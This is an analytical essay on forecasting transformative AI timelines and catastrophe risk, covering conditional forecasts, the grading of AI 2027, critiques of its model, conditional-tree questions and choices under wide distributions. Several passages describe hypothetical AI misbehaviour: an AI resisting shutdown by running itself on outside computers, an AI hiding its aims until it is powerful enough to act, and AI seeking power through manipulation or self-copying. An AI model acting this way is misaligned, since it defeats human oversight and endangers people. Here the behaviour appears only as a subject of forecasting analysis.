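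Ord supports broad timelines by citing the width of these combined forecasts, whose 80% intervals run from years to centuries. Part of that width reflects large disagreements among researchers. But some of it arises only because the questionnaire asked the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups the question in different ways, and the forecasts average the two groups' answers.

The survey's results also depend on the curve the analysts chose. Each respondent gave just three points, and the analysts fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to them before averaging everyone's curves. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 34% within 40. A gamma curve fitted to these points reaches 90% after about 220 years. A curve that levels off at 70%, leaving 30% for "never", gives 10%, 19% and 32% at the same dates but never reaches 90%. Both curves fit the answers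 almost equally well, but the gamma curve always rises to 100%, so using it assumes the event will eventually happen. The far end of the survey's interval therefore depends more on the choice of curve than on researchers' opinions. The early end is more reliable because respondents gave probabilities or dates close to it. In December 2024 AI Impacts published a reanalysis with open-source code, so anyone can try another curve.

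### Conditions that excuse a miss

Two people can agree on the event and still forecast different things if only one of them assumes that nobody will interfere with AI development. The AI Futures Project was inconsistent about this until August 2026. Its supporting documents implied that its forecasts allowed for delays such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed no such delays. That August, the project decided to assume the fastest feasible progress.

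To get from a conditional forecast to a plain one, a listener needs two more probabilities:

P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival, given a slowdown)

If a forecaster gives arrival a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, the overall probability of arrival is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%. Someone who heard the 60% figure but missed its condition would think the forecaster's overall probability was 60% instead of 40%.

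A forecaster who leaves a condition unstated can also add it after the forecast fails. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and nothing arrives. They can then say that the forecast assumed no slowdown, and in almost any year they could cite a postponed product, a new law or a chip shortage. If the milestone had arrived, nobody would have mentioned slowdowns. A forecaster who can cancel every failure this way and still count every success will score best by always forecasting 100%, whatever they believe, so proper scoring rules no longer reward honesty.

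The condition in the November forecast, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", is public, which is a great improvement. But "substantial" is vague, and it isn't clear whether a three-month delay at one company would count. A slowdown is also not a remote possibility. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, so they hope their own condition fails. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

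Forecasts on the Metaculus question, by contrast, have to account for whatever governments and markets do. Its forecasters list American regulation, a war over Taiwan and a collapse in funding among the things that could change the date. Metaculus's date of April 2030 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 therefore partly answer different questions, and some of the gap between them would remain even if everyone agreed about the technology. Grace and colleagues' survey asked respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. A nuclear war would clearly be such a disruption, but respondents had to guess whether a ban on advanced AI would count as one.

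Asking people to forecast under the same condition can also help show whether they disagree about its consequences or only about how likely it is. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and what would happen to society, under several hypothetical conditions. This was a small pilot, useful mainly as a format for larger surveys.

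### Putting a date on catastrophe

In January 2026 the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, but the article reported that the new forecast contained no guess about when AI might destroy humanity.

Most published estimates of the probability that AI will end in disaster, which people in the field call "P(doom)", have no date either. In a well-known example from the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave about a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). The question was about the long run, so the answer could mean 5% by 2040 or 5% by 2400.

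A P(doom) with no date can hide large disagreements about the near future. Suppose Narrow, Wide and Even all have a P(doom) of 20%. Each thinks that catastrophe would follow arrival immediately or not at all, and that the chance of catastrophe doesn't depend on when arrival comes. Only Wide gives any probability to "never". Their probabilities of catastrophe by the end of 2036 are then 18% for Narrow, 12% for Wide and 2% for Even. A government deciding what to do this decade would want those three numbers, which it couldn't work out from the 20% alone.

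In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate that the risk of human extinction within a decade was above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. This estimate has a definite event and a deadline of September 2036. Because Hubinger judged current models low-risk, it also implies that most of the danger comes from newer systems that arrive before that deadline.

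"Above 10%" is still hard to grade because it covers both 11% and 60%. If people are alive in late 2036, the squared penalty is about 0.01 for a forecast of 11% and 0.36 for a forecast of 60%.

### Rewriting a warning

Outsiders sometimes have to supply the details a forecast leaves out. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, set out a specific test for it, and put the chance of the test being met by then at about 6%. With the test in writing, readers could see that the author expected the prediction to fail, although he thought AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years.

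A warning from November 2026 is harder to check. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress, with "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months". This is Mowshowitz's summary of a long interview, and Christiano may well have been more exact. The word "potential" means that no outcome could prove the warning wrong. If no takeover has happened by the end of November 2027, there may still have been the potential for one. Here is one way to make a similar warning checkable, using invented details and probabilities.

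| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system keeps itself running for 30 days on computers outside its developer's control, after the developer has tried to shut it down and without any person deliberately helping it |
| Judge | Two out of three investigators named in advance, using incident reports and access to the developer's records |
| Deadline | The event happens by 30 November 2027, and the judges rule by the end of February 2028 |
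| Condition | Before the event, neither of the two leading companies has paused the training of more capable models for three months or longer |
| Probability | 8% if the condition holds, and 6% overall |

The phrase "before the event" is needed because an escape might itself cause a pause. Without it, the judges would then have to cancel a forecast that had come true. The clause about human help excludes cases in which thieves steal a model and run it themselves. The two probabilities are consistent if a pause is 30% likely and would cut the risk to about 2%.

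The event is deliberately much less severe than a takeover, because the judges must still be alive to decide whether it happened. It is also easier to satisfy by accident. A fairly simple program that copies itself from computer to computer could qualify, so a careful definition would require a minimum level of ability. An AI able to hide could cause the opposite mistake, with the judges recording no event when one had occurred. Neither problem has a perfect fix, but anyone can point them out before the deadline and propose better wording, which nobody can do with "potential takeover".

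A forecaster who expects the danger later can keep the same event and judges and give probabilities for more deadlines, such as 15% by the end of 2030 and 25% by the end of 2040. The forecast would be wide, and others could check it at each date.

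## Testing a long-range forecast on events that come earlier

Even when a forecast has several deadlines, it can be years before anyone can check it, so critics often ask for predictions they can check sooner. They argue that if forecasters understand AI well enough to say when it will transform the world, they should be able to say what it will do next year.

### The demand for bold predictions

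In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who can time AGI should also make many correct predictions about the period before it. The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy replies that Cotra's report gave a wide distribution and didn't claim to time AGI precisely, so nobody should expect it to come with a detailed account of the near future. The character also says that Yudkowsky's own views must imply a median, and asks why he doesn't have to meet the same standard. Yudkowsky says he has never tried to work out a median year, and that a model solid enough to produce a median of 2050 should also produce bold predictions about the years before it.

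The reply is right that a forecaster can arrive at a median with very little knowledge. Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving each year, if it has not arrived before, has a median about 23 years away. They need no opinion about chips or training methods, and their forecast doesn't predict what next year's systems will be able to do.

Yudkowsky is right about forecasts that come from a model of how AI advances. Cotra's growth rates, for example, were also predictions about the next few years, and one of them failed early even though her final distribution was wide. But near-term predictions don't have to be bold, since a long series of modest ones can show that a model is bad.

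Yudkowsky also tries an easier test, running the model backwards. The model assumes that better methods halve the computing power needed for a task every two to three years, which would have made AI about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. A programmer using 2006 methods should then have been able to match any 2021 AI by using 50 times as much computing power. Yudkowsky finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers. The Open Philanthropy character insists that the model fits the past well, but Yudkowsky suspects that hindsight influenced the choice of trend. Hindsight is a real weakness of backward tests, but this one cast doubt on the assumed rate of improvement in methods, the input that later turned out to be much too low.

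He also made his own nearer-term prediction, suspecting that GPT-3's design, scaled up and trained with the methods of the time, would level off not far above GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. AI has gone far beyond that level, but developers also changed how they train their models, so he could say that nobody tested his prediction.

Early events can show which of two forecasters is more accurate much sooner than waiting for the milestone can. Narrow gives a 90% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by the end of 2028, and Wide gives 85%, so its absence by then would favour Narrow by only 1.06 to 1. Suppose Narrow also gives a 75% chance that AI will by then complete month-long software projects four times out of five, and Wide gives 40%. Success would favour Narrow by 1.9 to 1, and failure would favour Wide by 2.4 to 1. If both had said 75%, the result would favour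 neither.

### Grading *AI 2027*

One way to test a long-range forecast early is to write it as a scenario with dates and grade it as the dates pass. Kokotajlo tried this before *AI 2027*, in an August 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he evaluates in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Old predictions that people still discuss are often the ones that turned out well. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it was famous before most of its dates had passed.

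Only some of the sentences in the scenario are serious predictions. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to give the most likely course of events on the main points, including timing, misalignment and the government's involvement. They then had to fill in details that they considered individually unlikely, such as exactly what goals the AI would have. A grader has to decide whether each statement is a prediction or one of these added details.

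The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario by converting each numerical prediction into a pace. If AI takes twelve months to reach a level that the scenario's AI reached in nine, the pace is 9/12, or 75%. In its first grading, in early 2026, the group put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and published a spreadsheet of the individual results.

That figure depended heavily on how the group averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The group thought this gave computing too much weight, so it averaged within each category first and got a pace between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the scenario, AI has fully automated coding by about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At a pace of 58%, those 21 months become 36, which puts the event in April 2028. At 84%, they become 25,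 which puts it in May 2027, eleven months earlier.

By August 2026 the group put the pace at roughly 70–90%, which moves the same event to between March and October 2027. Part of the rise from 65% may come from changes in the grading. The group dropped predictions about benchmarks and computing power from 2025, and left out one about the leading Chinese company's computing power because it had too little data. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, which reduced the pace on that measure even though nothing new had happened.

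The group also compared events with the scenario's descriptions of the wider world.

| Subject | In the scenario | The AI Futures Project's finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents, mid-2025 | Impressive but unreliable, and not widely used | Broadly right |
| Leading US company, late 2025 | Three to nine months ahead of its rivals | At most two months ahead |
| Best Chinese models, mid-2026 | About six months behind | About four months behind on one index, probably more in reality |
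| Chinese government, mid-2026 | Merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority | No sign of this |
| Leading company's security, 2026 | Can stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Probably not good enough yet |
| Public attention to AI | Grows quickly | No growth in the survey chosen as the measure, and the largest error |

For the last row, the group wondered whether it had picked a bad survey, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. It may well have, but graders who change a measure after seeing the result can excuse almost any miss. Other predictions were too easy to be much of a test. One was that companies would train models to follow written specifications, which they were already doing when the scenario came out.

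A pace of 75% is a good result for a scenario this detailed. The scenario shows roughly its authors' mode, as a commenter points out in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. Their medians were later, so they expected events to happen more slowly than the scenario describes. If the pace holds, an AI that can replace a company's best programmers will arrive well before 2030, Lifland's median when the scenario came out.

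It is much less certain whether this pace will hold. The predictions graded so far all come from the slower part of the scenario. The scenario then goes from automated coding to superintelligence within a year because AI speeds up AI research, and a good match in 2025 and 2026 hardly tests that. The pace could also fall if growth in computing power and staff slows. The group expected this slowdown in its first grading, and allowing for it delayed the start of the year leading to superintelligence from late 2027 to mid-2028.

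Kokotajlo gave the grading some weight in his forecast. A pace of 75% implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027 and a pace of 60% implied early 2028, and he noted that three other methods gave similar dates. The agreement made him more confident, but perhaps it should have done so only slightly, because he chose the inputs for the other methods himself and the group admits that its members may have leaned towards values that confirmed what they already thought.

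### An early test of the model behind the scenario

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the model that the AI Futures Project had used to support the scenario's dates. Critics could test this model straight away by checking whether its parts made sense and whether it fitted the past.

The simpler version of the model extends a trend that METR had measured. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that AI completes with a stated reliability. With a required success rate of 80%, the model started from a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and his co-forecaster gave a probability of about 40–45% to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take:

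months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

Ten doublings take 29 months and bring the horizon to 256 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The trend's starting point also hardly matters. An AI with a horizon of 15 billionths of a second would need about 36 more doublings to catch up, which would add only 15 months on this curve. Another critic put that starting value into the full simulation and found that the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

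titotal also ran the model backwards in time and found it implied that AI had sped up AI research since 2022 by far more than the 3–30% that one of the forecasters had estimated. Finally, titotal drew six curves that each fitted METR's data, or at least the part that someone who believed in that curve would consider relevant. Depending on the curve, an AI able to replace programmers would arrive anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never. METR had only 11 data points, too few to support a model with many adjustable inputs.

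The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It blamed the poor fit to the past largely on a bug and said that fixing it greatly improved the fit. It paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The corrections, together with some of the group's own improvements, moved the median in Lifland's version from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The one direct fix from titotal accounted for nine months of the delay.

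The group now thinks it should have given the superexponential trend a probability above 45%, for two reasons. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend would never reach. Second, long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less new ability than going from one minute to two. The critique had already questioned whether an infinite horizon means anything, and pointed out that AI has far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from.

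The group's arguments make it plausible that the trend will bend upwards at some point. They don't show that each doubling will take 10% less time than the one before, or that the bend had begun in 2025, and the early dates depended on both assumptions.

The group also defends the model by arguing that people have to make plans that depend on when AI arrives, and that an imperfect model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. This seems right as long as the forecaster allows for the model being wrong, as Lifland had done by choosing a later median than his model's. After the corrections, the model's forecast came close to his.

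Grading can eventually distinguish between the six curves, starting with the extreme ones. The fastest curve predicted an AI able to replace programmers in mid-2026, so it has already failed. The others will take longer to separate, since a scenario that is on schedule in its second year could fit several of them.

### Choosing questions that would change someone's mind

Scenario writers choose predictions that make a coherent story, but many of these would not change anyone's mind about anything important, whether or not they came true. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute paper, tested a way to find early events that would change people's minds. Its final question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. The method works equally well for arrival dates.

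A conditional tree starts with a person's probability for the final question. The interviewer asks the person for an event that is at least 10% likely to happen by an earlier date, such as 2030, and would change this probability a lot. The tree then splits into a branch where the event happens and one where it doesn't, each with its own probability for the final question. Later events can split the branches again.

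The value of information measures how much the answer to an early question c should change a person's belief about the final question U, on average:

value = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D is relative entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is:

D(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Wide gives a 55% chance of arrival by the end of 2036 and a 40% chance that AI can do the month-long software projects by the end of 2028. Suppose the probability of arrival would rise to 85% if AI can do them. It must then fall to 35% if AI can't, because 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 35% = 55%. The value of the question is:

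0.4 × 0.296 + 0.6 × 0.117 = 0.19 bits

Wide's uncertainty about arrival by 2036, measured by entropy, is 0.99 bits. The answer should remove about 19% of it, which makes this a very good question. Suppose instead that a spectacular event has only a 1% chance of happening by 2028 but would raise Wide's probability of arrival by 2036 to 99%. Learning whether it happens should remove only 0.008 bits, less than 1% of the uncertainty, because the event almost certainly won't happen and its absence would barely change Wide's forecast.

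When the final event is very unlikely, learning whether an improbable early event happens can be very informative. One superforecaster in the study gave extinction a 0.1% chance. This person gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems shutting many people out of their money, votes, travel, housing or jobs by 2030, and a 10% chance to extinction if that happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so cases in which the early event happens made up half of this forecaster's total extinction risk. Learning whether it happens would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction by 25% on average.

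McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions, along with some of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The difference was statistically significant, and nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones.

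Most of the questions still removed very little uncertainty. The best one removed 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, and the best popular question removed 0.3%. There were so few forecasters that one person's strong opinion could decide how a question ranked. The forecaster with the 25% question accounted for most of that question's average of 3.6%, and none of the differences between individual questions was significant.

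The results also depend on people knowing how they would react to the earlier events. Two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their own estimates of extinction risk between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up the next year, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. Either events or thinking through the scenarios had changed their minds. The answers to most of the questions on the list would not have moved them that far. The first questions resolve in 2030, so no one can compare the changes people predicted with the changes they make until then. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), members of the public can forecast the final question, four of the most informative early ones, and the final question again under each of the four.

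McCaslin and colleagues have a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much two people expect the answer to a question to reduce their disagreement. It is negative when they expect the answer to increase their disagreement. Narrow and Wide could use this measure to choose their next test, and it would lead them to avoid anything they both expect.

### Forecasts that have already come due

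Some dated forecasts about AI can already be checked. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. The score is little help in judging the forecasters' skill because the predictions come without probabilities, and getting half right would be excellent if the predicted events were unlikely but poor if they were very likely.

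Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to judge. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers to a survey with the results at the end of that year:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Hacking | 62% | 82% |

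Epoch AI also judged that the median forecasts were basically right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and fairly close on the programming test SWE-Bench Verified. This is a good record for forecasts made a year ahead in a fast-moving field.

Forecasts over longer periods did much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions about extinction and about the next few years, and the institute graded the nearer-term ones in 2025. Three were about how well AI would do by mid-2025 on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Superforecasters had put the chances of AI doing as well as it did at 9%, 7% and 20%, and experts had put them at 21%, 25% and 44%. AI also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance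 and experts 8.6%. Across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should eventually provide a better record, because the same large group of experts repeatedly forecasts what will happen by specific dates. Most of its published forecasts are for 2027, 2030 and later, so few can be graded yet.

Benjamin Todd's review of October 2026 found that almost everyone except company leaders had made forecasts that were too low, and that superforecasters and the public missed by the most. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most, but even he had predicted a FrontierMath score of only 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached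 94% by September.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress, and events moved at 70–90% of the speed it predicted. Over these two years, the people who expected the most dramatic progress were more accurate than most of those who thought such expectations absurd. This is some evidence for early arrival dates, though two years of rapid progress could still be followed by a slowdown.

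### Too narrow or centred in the wrong place

If a forecaster gave 7% to what then happened, their distribution may have had the right central value but been too narrow, in which case the remedy is to widen it. It may also have had the wrong central value, in which case the remedy is to shift it.

The direction of the misses helps show whether forecasts were too narrow or centred in the wrong place. Forecasts that are too narrow but centred correctly should miss on both sides. On AI, nearly all the large misses in the tournament and in Todd's review were on the same side, which suggests that the forecasts were centred too low. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the three benchmark results gives a combined chance of about 1 in 740, but this treats the results as independent, and anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was bound to get all three wrong.

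Wider distributions would still have helped. Suppose the superforecasters' forecasts were bell curves that gave chances of 9%, 7% and 20% to results at least as good as the real ones. Doubling the width of each curve would have raised these chances to about 25%, 23% and 34%, and the results would not have seemed surprising. It would also have made the forecasters vaguer about everything they had right. Moving the centres up would have avoided most of the misses without this loss of precision, but only someone who already knew the direction of the error could have done it.

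For arrival dates, the error in time matters as well as the error in the score. Todd's forecast of 32% is far below 94%, but if Todd and Epoch AI were using the same set of problems, models had passed 32% by the end of 2025, so the forecast was late by a year or a little more. The revenue forecast was wrong by at least five months. Benchmark scores can go from low to high within a couple of years, so a modest error in timing can produce a large error in the score. An error of about a year would matter a great deal to Narrow, who puts 60% on just three years, but would hardly affect Wide's distribution.

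The errors also seem to grow with the length of the forecast. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, while Todd's longer-range forecast for the same benchmark was far too low. If a forecaster has the rate of progress slightly wrong, the resulting error will be small after one year but large after four. Good one-year forecasts are therefore only weak evidence that the same person's 20-year forecast is reliable.

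### From benchmarks to catastrophe

The superforecasters in the tournament underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, and they also gave a much lower probability to human extinction from AI. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared individual participants, it found no clear relationship between accuracy on the early questions and views about long-run risk. The results so far therefore don't show that the superforecasters gave extinction too low a probability because they underestimated the technology, or which group's estimate of the risk to trust.

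Conditional trees suggest a reason. For each event, the table shows how likely each group thought it was, the factor by which it would multiply their estimate of extinction risk, and the share of their uncertainty that learning whether it happened would remove.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance, factor, share | Experts: chance, factor, share |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes a strict Turing test before 2030 | 43%, 1.1, 0.3% | 57%, 0.8, 0.2% |
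| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | 53%, 1.0, 0.1% | 60%, 1.4, 4.2% |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, votes or travel by 2030 | 16%, 13, 3.6% | 37%, 1.9, 1.3% |
| A developer has to shut down a costly AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 38%, 2.4, 1.6% | 54%, 1.4, 3.0% |
| AI accidentally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 6%, 23, 6.3% | Not asked |

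The superforecasters thought AI was slightly more likely than not to match human intelligence before 2040, and on average, knowing this would happen would not have changed their estimate of extinction risk. So they can't have been sceptical mainly because they expected AI to remain weak. Their average estimate of the risk was 0.25%. Even if all of that risk came from futures in which AI matches people by 2040, the risk in those futures would be less than 0.5%. Showing them another benchmark record would be pointless, because they doubt that capable AI would kill everyone.

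The experts' average estimate was 17%, and they would have raised it somewhat if AI matched human intelligence. They would have learned more from questions about whether anyone could make such an AI safe. One was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI that was both generally capable and did well on tests of alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its makers intended. Knowing the answer would have removed 15% of their uncertainty. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from four to six experts per question.

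There is also a limit to how much evidence of advancing capabilities can raise the probability of catastrophe. If an event has probability P(c), learning that it has happened can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 1/P(c). Wide gives a 55% chance of arrival by 2036, so becoming certain of it could raise Wide's probability of catastrophe by that date by a factor of at most 1.8. A larger increase would require evidence about what the AI does after it arrives.

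The grading of *AI 2027* contains hardly any evidence of this second kind. The scenario's numerical predictions are mainly about what AI can do and the resources behind it. One of the few predictions about misbehaviour whose date has passed was that by late 2025 AI in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The AI Futures Project was unsure how to grade it. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had called itself "MechaHitler", but users had provoked some of this. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because good behaviour in 2025 is as consistent with the ending where AI kills almost everyone as with a safe one. In that ending, the AI hides its aims until it is powerful enough to act.

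The question about power-seeking is a better test, because both groups thought the event reasonably likely and both would change their estimates. The event counts if developers have to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it does something like taking control of financial accounts, manipulating people or copying itself to other computers. The experts' estimate of extinction risk would rise from 17% to about 24% if this happened by 2050, and fall to about 10% if it did not.

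## What a wide distribution tells someone who must decide

Most of the events that would change these estimates are years away, and people who fund or regulate AI work have to decide before then. For them, a forecast is useful if it changes which action is best. Its value is how much better the new action is expected to be than the old one, given the new probabilities.

### One choice under four forecasts

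Suppose that in January 2027 a charity can afford only one of two projects. A training programme for safety researchers is worth 10 points if the milestone arrives after the end of 2031, and nothing if it arrives sooner, because the students won't be ready. An emergency plan for AI companies is worth 30 points if the milestone arrives by the end of 2031, and nothing if it arrives later, because the plan will be out of date. If p is the probability of arrival by the end of 2031, the expected values are:

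programme = 10 × (1 − p)

plan = 30 × p

The plan is the better choice when p is above 25%. If the charity hears only Wide's median, late 2035, and treats it as the date, p is zero and it funds the programme. Under Wide's full distribution, p is 35%, so the plan is worth 10.5 points and the programme 6.5. Hearing the full distribution would therefore lead the charity to choose the plan and gain 4 points.

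All four forecasts in this table have the same median, late 2035.

| Forecast | 80% interval | Arrival by the end of 2031 | Programme | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One date, taken as certain | None | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| A bell curve | 2032 to 2038 | 5% | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Wide | 2028 to after 2066 | 35% | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Wide, with everything after 2046 moved into 2037–46 | 2028 to 2044 | 35% | 6.5 | 10.5 |

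The answer is the same in the last two rows, although their intervals differ by more than twenty years. It makes no difference to this charity whether the milestone arrives in 2045, in 2080 or never.

At some stakes, the width of the distribution also doesn't affect the choice. If the plan were worth only 10 points, the charity should choose it only when p is above 50%, so the median alone would determine the choice. If the plan were worth 200 points, the charity should choose it when p is above about 5%, a threshold that even the bell curve narrowly exceeds. Wide and the bell curve lead to different choices only when the threshold lies between 5% and 35%.

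So the charity needs only one point on the curve. With a threshold of 25%, that point is the date by which arrival is 25% likely, which for Wide is mid-2030. Someone with other stakes or another deadline needs a different point, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve even if each reader uses little of it.

### Ord's mixed portfolio

In the essay for Forethought, Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Ord argues against planning only for the next term, even though it is the most likely, because nobody would then be hedging against an earlier arrival or using the extra time that a later one would allow. On these figures, there is a 65% chance that arrival falls outside the next term.

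A spread of probabilities justifies a mixed portfolio when returns diminish, but not by itself. If every extra dollar did as much good as the last, and the stakes were the same in every term, the best policy would be to put everything on the most likely term. Suppose instead that work aimed at a term achieves the square root of its share of the budget if AI arrives in that term, and nothing otherwise. The best shares are then proportional to the squares of the probabilities, or roughly 28%, 44%, 6% and 21%. This mixture has an expected value of 0.52, compared with 0.35 for putting everything on the next term.

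Ord also recommends spending somewhat more on early arrival than its probability alone justifies, because the world would be least prepared for it. Doubling the stakes for the current term raises its share of the budget from 28% to 61%.

Those term shares are out of date, because Lifland and colleagues gave early arrival a much higher probability in November. Suppose the current term has a 60% probability and the later terms divide the rest in their old proportions. With equal stakes, the best share for the current term is 86%, and the mixture beats a bet on that term alone by only 8%. Ord's advice is therefore much less useful to someone who accepts the November forecast.

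Anyone planning for late arrival also has to plan for how the world will have changed by then. Ord points out that by 2035 China would have had 13 years under American export controls to build its own chip industry, and that other companies might lead the field. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AI were two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

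### How much a slow project loses

Another book about the risks from AI would need about five years to have an effect. On Ord's own forecast, the chance of being too late lowers the book's expected value by only a fifth, though he once thought there was no time to write one.

Under Wide's forecast the book keeps 65% of its value, and under Narrow's it keeps 30%. If the book's full value is three times that of the best quick project, Wide should write it and Narrow should not, since 3 × 30% is slightly less than 1. If its full value is ten times as much, both should write it. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after its value is reduced in this way. He adds that work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. This favours quick projects, and it can matter more than the risk that a slow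 project finishes too late.

He thinks governments and academics prepare too little for early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may prepare too little for late arrival. Individuals need not divide their time among all the dates, as long as someone is working on each.

### Convenient dates and waiting for certainty

A minister who hears a wide forecast may feel free to believe whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider that outcome credible. In the charity's example, picking 2040 as the date means setting p to zero instead of Wide's 35%.

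Ord also warns against waiting until the uncertainty is resolved, which he thinks is very unlikely to happen before the events themselves. That seems a little too strong, since one METR report moved several forecasts a long way in November. Still, Wide gives a 15% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, so a government that waits two years for better evidence accepts a 15% chance of having only hasty responses left.

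One reader who agreed with Ord about wide distributions still thought that most people should work on early arrival. This reader put a 50% chance on the full automation of AI research within five years, and argued that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. This can change a decision without changing the forecast. Suppose the charity's two projects are worth 10 points each at the date they are designed for. The plan keeps 6 points if arrival is late, and the programme keeps 1 if it is early. Under Wide's forecast:

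plan = 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 6 = 7.4

programme = 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 1 = 6.85

Without the carry-over, the programme would have won by 6.5 to 3.5. Decision-makers have to judge case by case whether real projects carry over like this. Methods for monitoring an AI's reasoning might be useful for decades, but a plan that depends on which companies lead in 2027 probably won't be.

Another reader wanted more work on delaying AI, and a delay would change the date being forecast. Someone deciding whether to support a pause needs a forecast that assumes no pause, like the one from November, while an author deciding whether to start a book needs one that includes the chance of a pause.

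### Are the probabilities good enough for governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They don't mind if companies or individuals use such numbers, but a government has to justify its actions to the public, and they hold that it should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt people who had hoped to benefit from open models.

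An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers, who form a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor find no reference class for extinction from AI. People have proposed animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither is evidence about whether humans could lose control of a superintelligent AI.

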